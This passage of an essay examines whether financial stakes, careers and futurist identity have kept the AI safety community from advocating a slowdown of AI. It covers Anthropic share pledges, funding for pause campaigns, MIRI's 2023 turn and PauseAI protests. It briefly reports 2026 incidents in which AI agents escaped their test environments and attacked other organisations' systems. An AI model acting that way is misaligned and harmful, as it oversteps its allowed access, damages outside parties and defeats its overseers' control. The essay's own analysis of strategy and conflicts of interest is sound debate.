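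Still, the letter is evidence against the strongest version of the charge, that working at a laboratory makes it unthinkable to discuss slowing AI in public. More than a thousand employees signed the letter, which asked for the means to slow AI. Their leaders may even have found it easier to speak because so many staff agreed, which would support the case for influence from inside. But it is equally possible that staff signed because their leaders had spoken out first. The order of events doesn't settle the question, because leaders and employees talk to each other all the time.

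Nanda signed. Ten months earlier he had declined to call for a ban and had doubted that even 50 laboratory employees would ask the world to shut down all the laboratories. His signature does not contradict that. He was still at Google, but any one of three things might have been enough for him to sign: the request was one that a sceptic about bans could accept, a thousand colleagues were signing with him, and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack the week before.

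## Whether money and careers steer the community away from slowing AI

Some of the people who decline to call for a pause would lose a lot of money if one happened. In 2025 Michael Dickens, an effective altruist who writes about where to donate, listed reasons he found it hard to trust that AI safety people really cared about AI safety. He wrote that many of them worked or had worked at AI companies and stood to profit from faster progress, as did some grantmakers. He looked briefly at several funders and found financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund.

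He also described a conflict of interest unrelated to shares. Many safety researchers trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and they often conclude that machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. A pause might take that work away from them.

Neel Nanda replied in the same thread that the conflicts seemed real, but people who just wanted fun machine learning work could find it in plenty of other places. He knew many safety staff at DeepMind and its rivals who had entered the field because arguments about AI risk convinced them, and he would be shocked if half of them were not highly motivated by reducing that risk. He thought it more reasonable to be sceptical of senior leaders.

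Nanda's reply counters the idea that these researchers don't care, but enjoyment can still influence someone who does. A person who fears extinction and loves programming can choose between laboratory research, theory, policy and campaigning, and she would probably sometimes lean towards the one she likes. Dickens's point is also limited, because a pause in training larger models would leave researchers with all the existing ones to study. Only a much broader ban would put them out of work.

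### Who owns shares in the laboratories

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Anthropic went public in November 2026, in the largest share offering in history. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* (2026) reports Forbes's estimate that Tallinn had invested about $60 million and still owned 1.15% of the company. At the offering price, that stake would have been worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he paid. Tallinn has not disclosed his exact stake, according to Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*

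Tallinn has more invested in AI laboratories than most people in AI safety, but this has not kept him quiet. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 asking AI developers to pause for six months. He told Semafor (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023) that he had invested to "displace money that doesn't care", but that this plan had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign the letter, and saw a "dissonance" between their private concern and their avoidance of public action.

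Tallinn is an unusual case, though. He was already rich from selling Skype, and in 2023 his Anthropic shares were worth far less than they are now. His example shows that an investor can campaign against the interests of a company he partly owns, but it is weak evidence of how an employee would act if most of her wealth were in company shares.

Tallinn has other people choose which projects his philanthropy supports, reportedly because of his investments. A critic of this arrangement thought those people might favour the industry more than they realised. Delegating stops Tallinn from personally rejecting a proposal that would hurt his shares, but his philanthropy still has more to spend when AI companies do well.

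Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, went further by moving their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid personally profiting, a spokesperson said, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). They did not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't see what it funds. The couple also created Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. If personal profit had been making them cautious about slowing AI, that reason is gone. But they may still care about the value of the shares, since a higher price means more money for good causes.

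FTX, the other large early investor with ties to effective altruism, no longer has a stake. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake sold for $884 million in 2024, after the exchange collapsed, and that the proceeds went towards repaying customers.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

Anthropic's founders and employees could soon become much larger donors than Tallinn or Moskovitz. Most of the money is still in shares, and these estimates depend on the share price:

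| Source | Estimated value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | $112 billion | They have pledged 80% of their equity |
| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion | Employees choose the causes |
| Company match for employees' pledges | About $53 billion | Anthropic adds shares to what employees give |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | Anthropic controls the spending |

The first figure, from KSL, uses the offering price of $83 a share. The others are TechCrunch estimates cited in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (2026). These estimates may overlap, since the founders also work for the company. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* (2026) reports that the shares fell below the offering price within a week and that the founders can withdraw their voluntary pledges.

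Nobody has published how much of this will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to safety research and groups associated with effective altruism. *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that about half of the employees take part in the matching programme. But Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times, counts a little over 60 current and former employees who have promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, an effective altruist pledge. That is equivalent to roughly 1% of the company's current staff of about 5,300. So the programme probably includes many people without strong ties to effective altruism, who may give to other things.

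Many employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, though they had earlier chances to sell some. In May 2025, The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that people with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that by March 2026 would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, and many employees seemed to think the company was worth more than its current price.

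Employees who pledge shares to charity still have a financial conflict, and Anthropic's matching programme can make it larger. According to an employee in an online discussion, the company adds three shares for each one that relatively early employees give, on up to half of their equity, and one for each share that later employees give, on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares and pledges half. She keeps $5 million, and charities can expect $20 million, including $15 million from the company. If a pause halves the share price, she loses $2.5 million and the charities lose $10 million. A purely selfish employee would worry only about her own loss, but a generous one has reason to worry about both and may find the charities' loss much easier to mention.

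The donations could also affect the organisations that receive them. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) asks what happens when an AI company's workforce becomes the main source of money for the organisations meant to oversee it. Donors could influence a watchdog without giving it any instructions. Its managers know which reports would upset their donors, and applicants who share the donors' outlook may find it easier to raise money. In one version of the argument, the effective altruism community is good at asking whether a project is cost-effective, but may struggle to ask whether its donors' financial interests have influenced what it counts as cost-effective.

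This is still mostly a prediction, because most of the money has not moved. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects other funders to play a large part. He also said of companies, in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Given that view, he might well fund tough oversight, though that is a different aim from slowing AI.

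Some limits on funding slowdown advocacy are explicit. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic has ruled out using its new fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The company does make separate political donations. When it gave to the political group Public First Action, it listed their shared priorities as transparency about AI models, a federal framework that does not override state laws without stronger protections, export controls on chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Slowing AI was not on the list, although Amodei called for a slower pace later that year. Employees have more freedom in their own giving. One wrote that the company's donation match covers registured US charities, and these include MIRI, which wants a halt.

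### Whether slowing AI gets less money

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025) makes the most direct claim about a funding gap. It responds to Tegmark's division of the safety community into two camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The essay claims that Plan 2 gets "much much" more money, and that even people who think Plan 2 is more likely to work should therefore expect an extra donation to do more good if it goes to Plan 1.

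That conclusion depends on the size of the gap. Suppose each doubling of a plan's budget brings the same amount of progress, and a donor thinks a doubling is worth five times as much for Plan 2 as for Plan 1. She should want Plan 2 to have five times the money. If Plan 2 has $100 million and Plan 1 has $5 million, the gap is twenty to one, and her next dollar does four times as much good in Plan 1. If the gap is only three to one, she should give to Plan 2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a funder can't justify every gap, however large, just by saying she prefers Plan 2.

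*Plan 1 and Plan 2* gives no figures for either plan, but its claim about which has more money is probably right, if only because the laboratories pay so many safety researchers. A reader of Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at around $550,000 a year. At that rate, 100 safety researchers would cost $55 million a year, excluding computing power. Elmore, by contrast, has complained that funders have turned her down.

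The size of the gap is much harder to establish, partly because many organisations don't fit into one plan. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* excludes most AI policy work from Plan 1, on the ground that much of it would do nothing to prevent extinction. Tests of dangerous abilities might help a company release a model, but they might also help governments decide when to make all developers stop. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants to OpenAI and MIRI don't show the size of the gap either, because MIRI was not yet campaigning for a halt.

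The Future of Life Institute, which organised both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, further complicates the claim because it is well funded. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The institute also funds research and other causes, so only some of this counts as support for Plan 1. Still, the largest known gift to an organisation that campaigns for a pause came from someone whose fortune did not depend on a frontier laboratory. Critics of the other donors would expect this, though it is only one gift.

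Even an exact measure of the gap would not show whether a desire to protect shares caused it, because other judgements could produce the same gap. Funders may have compared the two plans and decided that campaigns do less good for the money. They may fear that a campaign would fail and turn AI researchers against safety, which would make extra spending harmful. They may also think that no existing group has enough staff and political contacts to use a large grant well.

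*Plan 1 and Plan 2* also leaves open whether Open Philanthropy opposed Plan 1 or was just uncomfortable going beyond what respectable politics would accept. One commenter on the essay listed ten biases that push people towards Plan 2, with the desire for wealth first, but thought that wanting to feel important or in control was a bigger obstacle than wanting to be rich. Another critic, relying largely on things he had heard, thought Moskovitz's involvement in Democratic politics had limited the policy work Open Philanthropy would support, and did not blame any conflict of interest.

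A better test would be to send the same proposals to funders with and without shares in AI companies. If those without shares funded more slowdown advocacy, and both groups agreed on how well it works, a conflict of interest would be the likely explanation. Staff in both groups might still have similar blind spots. One critic who looked into the staff of five large AI safety funders found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism.

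### Careers and Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Money can also affect strategy through the jobs it pays for. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the safety community has built its own system for producing research, in which newcomers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field. MATS, for example, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. People who have spent years learning to study AI models will naturally look for jobs at laboratories, which pay well and have the newest models. Far less of this training would help someone organise a protest. Counting the graduates who join laboratories would show how strong this pull is, but not whether it changed anyone's mind, since some will have wanted such a job from the start.

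Joe Carlsmith is a better case for that purpose, because he published his views before he moved. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led a team that investigated the beliefs behind its AI spending. On 3 November 2025 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, where Karnofsky already worked, to help decide what character and values its model Claude should have.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit percent chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that in a wiser world none would be allowed to try. He supported coordinated limits to stop anyone from building it until people understood much better how to do so safely. The only good justification he saw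 for trying to build it was that someone else might do so anyway.

He joined Anthropic because he thought writing the rules for Claude might be the best way for him to help, and because he wanted to see how a laboratory really works after years of writing from a distance. He thought Anthropic did more good than harm in expectation, but was less sure of this than he would have liked. In any case, he thought a person could do good inside a harmful institution. He accepted that Anthropic might already employ too much of the safety community's talent, which could make people less willing to criticise it, and he called joining anyway "biting the bullet".

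His agreement with Anthropic about public speech was fairly generous. The company would have to approve what he wrote about his work there. He could write freely about everything else as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself, though he planned to keep its communications staff informed. He acknowledged that social pressure could still restrict him, and said that no longer being able to write as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

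One reader objected most to the shares. The reader wrote that someone whose job includes judging Claude should not lose huge sums if he concludes that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but decided to accept the shares for now. He wanted to be able to donate them, and also mentioned freedom in his career, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He might give them up later if his role or the wider situation changed. They would also take time to vest, so he would get none if he left too soon.

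An Anthropic employee replied that their shares hardly affected their decisions. They could not remember ever thinking about their equity when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed, and thought their social circle, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge biased them far more. If so, giving up the shares would remove only a small part of the problem. It would still be useful to outsiders, who can check whether researchers own shares but not how much friends influence their judgment.

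Owning company shares can occasionally make an employee's warning more persuasive. A reader pointed out that an employee who asks colleagues to put safety first can tell them doing so would cost her money too. The reader thought this did not work with the public, because many people already assume that companies talk about extinction to promote their products.

Carlsmith had not signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence when a reader asked him about it. He said that he supported the right kind of global prohibition but wanted to think more about the condition that the public must strongly support lifting it, and that he might still sign. Fear of offending his new employer seems unlikely to be why he hadn't signed, since he had just written that Anthropic might help cause human extinction. His case counts against the idea that people join laboratories only after persuading themselves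 that the danger is small. It fits better with a weaker charge, that someone can believe the world should stop building superintelligence and still find a job at a company trying to build it the most attractive option.

Over the next three months, Carlsmith posted two essays and a talk on the Effective Altruism Forum. They covered how human-like an AI's motivations need to be and how AI systems might do philosophy, and had little to do with slowing AI. But he was already writing about how to align AI before he joined Anthropic, so this doesn't show that the company changed what he writes about. A serious disagreement with the company once his shares are worth a lot would better test his independence.

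### People who gave up money to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo faced that choice at OpenAI. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the agreement never to criticise OpenAI, and so risked losing shares that he estimated made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He kept them, but he couldn't have counted on that when he decided.

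Kokotajlo was willing to give up the money to be able to speak, and it had not changed what he believed. Someone with the same equity but milder doubts might have signed. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its two endings, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the leading developer slows down.

Jacob Coxon also left money behind. According to CzechCrunch, he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of racing ahead when he left Anthropic in September 2026. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested and that he warned AI could kill everyone. Anthropic went public about two months later. People who want to give the money away might advise waiting for the shares before speaking, but that only makes sense if the warning can wait, and it means working on the technology in the meantime.

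## Whether changes in strategy since 2022 fit the identity explanation

Kokotajlo and Coxon left their labs to speak out, but between 2022 and 2026 many people who stayed in their jobs also changed their position on slowing AI. The order in which different groups changed position, and what had happened just before they did, provide another test of the explanations.

If ties to the laboratories determine people's strategy, those without ties should be the first to support a slowdown and laboratory staff the last, and new evidence should have little effect on either group. If futurist identity determines it, veterans of the transhumanist mailing lists should be slow to support a slowdown wherever they work. If people respond to reasons, they should change their position soon after the case for a slowdown changes, for example because a model is unexpectedly capable, a research programme fails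 or politicians seem willing to listen.

A delay alone proves little. Suppose new evidence raises everyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10% in 2023 to 25% in 2026. A campaigner who thinks a 10% risk justifies a slowdown will support one in 2023, while an engineer whose threshold is 25% will support one in 2026. Both have followed the evidence. The engineer's ties to frontier AI may still explain why she set a higher threshold, since she has more to lose from a slowdown. The delay becomes more suspicious if she keeps raising her threshold as evidence comes in.

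### The six-month letter

The argument over slowing AI had started before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Alexander's readers had pressed him about it that August, and Grace had been arguing with friends for months before she published her essay in December. A later reviewer of the essay recalled that their own strategy and other people's shifted a lot towards slowing AI around that time. ChatGPT came out about three weeks before the essay, so it's unclear from this recollection how much of the shift was due to the argument and how much to the product.

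OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. *Timeline of AI safety* dates a rise in calls to pause or shut down AI development to this letter. Within days, Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* that the letter asked for too little, and he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

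The institute had ties to the laboratories. It had held the conference that Landau-Taylor links to OpenAI's founding, and its co-founder Tallinn owned part of Anthropic. It still called for a pause very soon after GPT-4's release, as one would expect if strategy follows evidence. No leading laboratory paused, and signing the letter did not always mean restraint. Elon Musk signed it, then announced his own frontier laboratory, xAI, less than four months later.

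The letter also prompted polling on a pause. YouGov surveyed American adults the following week and found 58 to 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research group in effective altruism, repeated the question and got 51%. In August, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a survey in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the survey, campaigns for caution, but the gap is too wide for favourable wording alone to explain.

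Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote at the time that the survey appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", so people at the laboratories had this evidence in 2023. They could still reasonably think the public was wrong, but they could no longer object to a campaign on the grounds that the public would never support one.

The institute published the letter before these polls, so it couldn't have been responding to them. This complicates the idea that strategy follows political openings. People who wait for proof of public support depend on others to test whether an opening exists by acting without that proof.

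### Elmore and the pause debate

Elmore had heard the arguments about AI through effective altruism for around ten years before she began working on the problem in April 2023. In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, a 2024 interview with The Inside View, she said the letter and the polls had prompted her. The community had long stayed silent because the subject sounded too weird for the public and politicians. The polls seemed to remove that reason, so she expected other people to turn to public advocacy too, but they were much less interested than she had hoped.

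This is some of the better evidence for the identity view. A stated reason for the old strategy had become much weaker, yet most people kept the strategy, much as Yudkowsky kept his plan in the late 1990s after finding a new reason for it. But the polls weakened only one objection. People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without ever voting on the issue, and American opinion did not make China more likely to agree.

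That September, Elmore argued for public advocacy. She compared AI safety with animal welfare, where some groups negotiate with food companies while others protest. In her experience, radicals made the negotiators look reasonable and gave companies a reason to make concessions. AI safety had negotiators but almost no protesters. She predicted that if this continued, AI companies would control the public debate, and people who helped them would gain little of the influence they hoped for.

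She also thought the old approach had made sense until that year, because nobody outside the field would have listened. By 2025 she blamed a lack of courage and a wish to belong to an elite. Both explanations could be true, since people may adopt a strategy for good reasons and keep it for worse ones, but the earlier one makes the community's record before 2023 look much better.

Elmore made her case during an Effective Altruism Forum debate about pausing AI. Nora Belrose, who studied AI models at the nonprofit EleutherAI, opposed her, arguing that a pause would probably backfire, partly because alignment researchers learn by testing their methods on the newest models. Others preferred to save the pause for later, which Alexander called a "surgical pause". Elmore thought this would help anyone who wanted to obstruct safety. She argued that nobody knew when the right moment would come, that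 governments take years to act, and that a person who could tell exactly where the danger began would already have solved much of the problem. She told Alexander to list her position as a stop.

None of this depended on working at a frontier laboratory, since Belrose worked elsewhere and also opposed a pause. But Elmore also reported private conversations in which people at safety organisations did not necessarily disagree with her. Some worried that confronting the laboratories would harm another group that needed their goodwill. Others asked why she didn't wait for "warning shots", meaning AI accidents serious enough to alarm everyone but small enough to survive, after which they expected the public to rise up by itself. The first worry is a direct effect of ties to the laboratories, though people could also defend it as strategy. The second argument relied on a forecast, which events in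 2026 tested.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur who had become worried about AI after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He is unusually similar to the person in the counterfactual test, who meets the community's arguments without its ties to the laboratories, and he chose to protest. But he too waited until 2023, although the book had been out since 2014, so his lack of ties did not lead him to act much earlier than everyone else.

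Elmore started the American branch. Her first protest brought 25 people to Meta's building in San Francisco to oppose the free release of its language models. Her second was one of seven held around the world before the British government's AI safety summit that autumn. Journalists were much more interested in the first, and she concluded that they found a story about activists opposing a company easier to follow.

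In The Inside View, she described a kind of person common in technology who finds protest embarrassing. They associate it with the political left and believe that anyone clever would make a fortune or a backroom deal instead. This is a form of identity pressure, but it has nothing to do with the singularity. Someone could hate the idea of protesting and still have no objection to a treaty that bans superintelligence.

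### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI was one of the first groups to seek a halt, even though it grew out of the transhumanist mailing lists. Yudkowsky published his *TIME* article in March 2023, and the institute changed its priorities the same year. If futurist identity decided strategy, MIRI should have been one of the last groups to seek a halt.

MIRI explained in January 2024 that it would now try to persuade governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. If governments were not ready for a moratorium, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. In May, MIRI (2024) stated the goal more bluntly, under the heading "Shut it Down". It had to build most of the team for this from scratch. According to its later recap, MIRI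 started 2024 with two people in communications, one of whom had done most of that work alone for nearly a decade.

MIRI gave two main reasons. The first was that it had become less hopeful about alignment. In December 2020 Soares had written that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and a year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then more impressive than some staff had expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

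The second reason was that the public and politicians responded better than MIRI had expected. The *TIME* article was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and many readers without technical training reacted sensibly. At a Senate forum on AI, the majority leader opened by asking those present for their probability of doom. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the new hope as relative. The institute still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save anyone, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

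These dates fit a strategy that follows evidence, except that MIRI did not seek a halt until 2023, although its leaders had little hope left for alignment by the end of 2021. In between, it looked for new technical plans, debated other researchers and wrote up its views. MIRI explained that the obstacles to an international agreement had seemed so obvious that some solution built on alignment looked more promising, despite the lack of progress. Grace had complained about this double standard.

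Elmore thinks identity caused the delay. She told Shapira that Yudkowsky took longer than necessary to conclude that the world should have governance or a treaty. MIRI's explanation is compatible with this. MIRI had aimed its outreach at people who might do technical work, so it had little evidence about how anyone else would respond. Its surprise in 2023 suggests that it had never properly tested its low opinion of the public. A group less attached to being the one to solve the problem might have tested that opinion sooner.

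But Elmore's own history counts against her explanation. By her account, AI was never her identity, she had known the arguments for years, and she changed her position a few weeks after Yudkowsky did. If they both reached the same conclusion that spring, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 explains the timing better than his attachment to futurism. The comparison is imperfect because AI was his life's work and not yet hers, and she told Shapira she wished she had thought harder about it at the time.

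MIRI presents itself as following the advice to "keep your identity small" and dropping any strategy that turns out to be wrong. Its record partly supports this. It turned early on from speeding AI up to aligning it, built communities from about 2006, and then pursued two quite different research programmes. But nearly all of these plans relied on a few exceptional people finding the answer. Only the 2023 strategy relies mainly on governments and the public, and Elmore thinks MIRI adopted it too late.

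It took that step without giving up transhumanism. According to a footnote to the January 2024 announcement, Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should stop attempting alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather people enhance human minds first, perhaps by uploading them to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produces. One commenter asked whether extra effort might be better spent on uploading than on a pause, and another replied that uploading seemed many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years. A supporter of the identity explanation could answer that this plan let the two men oppose AGI without feeling like Luddites. That may be true, but it would mean that futurists can support a halt once they find a version that suits them.

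MIRI was openly giving up on the laboratories, but one of its staff, Lisa Thiergart, still preferred to influence them. In a dissenting note, she said she thought the institute was best at research, and that she expected convincing laboratory leaders and scientific advisers to achieve more in the next few years than regulation would.

### The 2025 book and the protests

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. PauseAI US held launch events in four American cities without help from MIRI. Elmore was shocked that LessWrong readers seemed more excited by critiques of the book than by the book. The site's team replied that LessWrong exists to discuss new ideas, and that its readers already knew the ones in the book. Elmore concluded that the readers cared more about the technical subject they had come for than about preventing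 the disaster.

Her explanation is possible, but it concerns attachment to a style of discussion, which makes it a different identity theory from the one about Luddites. The team's answer is also believable, because a site for intellectual argument is an unlikely place for a publicity campaign. Many readers may have praised the critiques simply because they agreed with them.

Politicians took more interest. Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. In early September, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. Elmore thinks the book clearly influenced Sanders. But that summer's incidents came between the meeting and the bill, so it is hard to know how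 much credit Soares and Yudkowsky deserve.

Protests grew more slowly. In 2025 PauseAI supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office, and in September Michaël Trazzi, who had interviewed Elmore for The Inside View, began a hunger strike there. The following March, Trazzi organised a protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race, where Soares and Elmore spoke. Transformer estimated the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The protesters made a mild demand, asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does too.

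In London, more than 300 people had marched that February from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported that hundreds walked to Downing Street on 21 November. These protests were much larger than the one by 25 people outside Meta, but the movement is still small.

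Some people had advised Elmore to wait for warning shots. By September 2026 these had come, as AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. But on 17 September, Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters, far fewer than those advisers had expected. Events so far have supported Elmore's 2024 claim that lasting movements only look spontaneous, and that somebody has to have organised people beforehand.

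Some of the organising now comes from outside the AI safety community. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the call for a national day of action on 20 October, listed more than twenty partners. Stop the AI Race was one, but so were National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. These three groups have no hopes for a singularity to give up and few friends at the laboratories. Their support for a freeze fits both the ties and identity explanations, but fear for people's jobs could also explain it.

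Some people who don't work for AI companies are also reluctant to build a mass movement. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer he worries that a popular campaign would take up everyone's complaints about AI and drop extinction, and would damage the field's reputation for expertise. The same article reports a 2025 poll he could cite, in which the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. His objection is strategic, and opponents can test it against what campaigns achieve.

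### Public opinion up to late 2026

If people in AI safety were waiting for public support before changing strategy, polling gives no clear reason for them to have done so in 2026 rather than 2023. Majorities have wanted slower AI for as long as pollsters have been asking. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC survey from late September. Three years earlier, 72% had wanted a slowdown, but the questions differ too much to show that support fell.

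Support for an actual pause depends heavily on how the question describes it. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, and 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans. Politico commissioned a survey in six countries that month. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that only 45 to 51% in each country wanted a pause, while 30 to 40% wanted development to continue. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) adds that Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 split 44% to 40%.

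The Politico question asked people to agree that AI was already good enough, which the bill's supporters did not have to accept. The bill's pause would also end once a regulator had set rules. A campaigner could honestly quote either result, but the two suggest quite different chances of success.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that few people want AI development to stop altogether. When the AI Policy Institute surveyed voters in June 2024, its director, Daniel Colson, similarly told TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* that stopping "is not seen as an option", and that voters overwhelmingly preferred development with guardrails. People also worry more about hacking and job losses than about extinction. In an October 2026 poll reported by The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high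 risk of AI hacking into secure systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost, and 33% saw a high risk of AI leading to human extinction.

So the public supports slowing AI more than safety people assumed before 2023, but its support for the permanent or very long halt that MIRI wants is doubtful. Given these numbers, a strategist could reasonably choose either a broad campaign for regulation or quiet work with officials.

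### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

Laboratory staff moved last, as the ties explanation predicts. The employees' letter of July 2026 and Amodei's September essay came more than three years after the six-month letter, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not signed. But the evidence clearly mattered too, since the employees' letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company.

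More researchers spoke up after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Common Dreams quotes Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that he and others "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this within a decade above 10%, though he thought present models posed little risk. Jason Wolfe, who still worked at OpenAI, called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

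The companies also interrupted some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cancelled a model release planned for October.

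These pauses are hard to reconcile with the idea that people with close ties to the frontier will carry on regardless of the evidence. The people who decided to pause had more money and status at stake than anyone else in AI, but they stopped when the danger became concrete.

But the pauses covered one company at a time, and the first ones lasted weeks. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and angry regulators, so self-interest would be enough to make it stop and fix the problem. Pausing until safeguards improve is also very different from asking governments to restrain every company. Karnofsky had argued in February that stopping alone for years wasn't viable for any company, and a two-week pause is consistent with that.

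Supporters of a surgical pause could claim some credit here, since the companies slowed down as the danger increased. Elmore's objection is also sound, because nobody had chosen the moment in advance. The companies paused after their agents had attacked outside systems, and a more capable system might not have left them time to react.

### Comparing people by background and workplace

MIRI's turn makes it difficult to blame the community's origins alone for its reluctance to slow AI. Four people whose histories are already familiar show the pattern:

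| | Works outside the laboratories | Works at a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| From the futurist mailing lists | Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt in March 2023 | Legg co-founded DeepMind and continued to build AI there |
| From effective altruism | Elmore began campaigning for a pause in April 2023 | Karnofsky argued in 2026 that Anthropic should not have to pause alone |

People in the same column took similar positions despite their different backgrounds, while positions varied within each row, where backgrounds were similar. Where people work seems to matter more than whether they once belonged to a futurist mailing list.

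Four chosen examples can't prove this, and people's beliefs may influence where they work as much as their workplace influences their beliefs. Legg, for example, already doubted Yudkowsky's safety-first approach in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Tallinn doesn't fit the pattern, because he had a great deal of money in the laboratories but still supported a pause. Belrose and Thiergart don't fit it either, since they worked elsewhere and preferred other strategies.

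MIRI also had unusually little to lose from a halt. It sold no products, its main research programme had by its own account failed, and its staff would not have lost access to anything they needed. MIRI is evidence that people from the singularity movement can still try to stop AI, but we can't tell from it how the same people would have acted if they had worked at DeepMind.

### The biologists who paused their own experiments

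A group of molecular biologists provides a better test of whether people so close to a technology can restrain it. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in some rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much easier way to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and copy them in bacteria, so many laboratories could now attempt such work.

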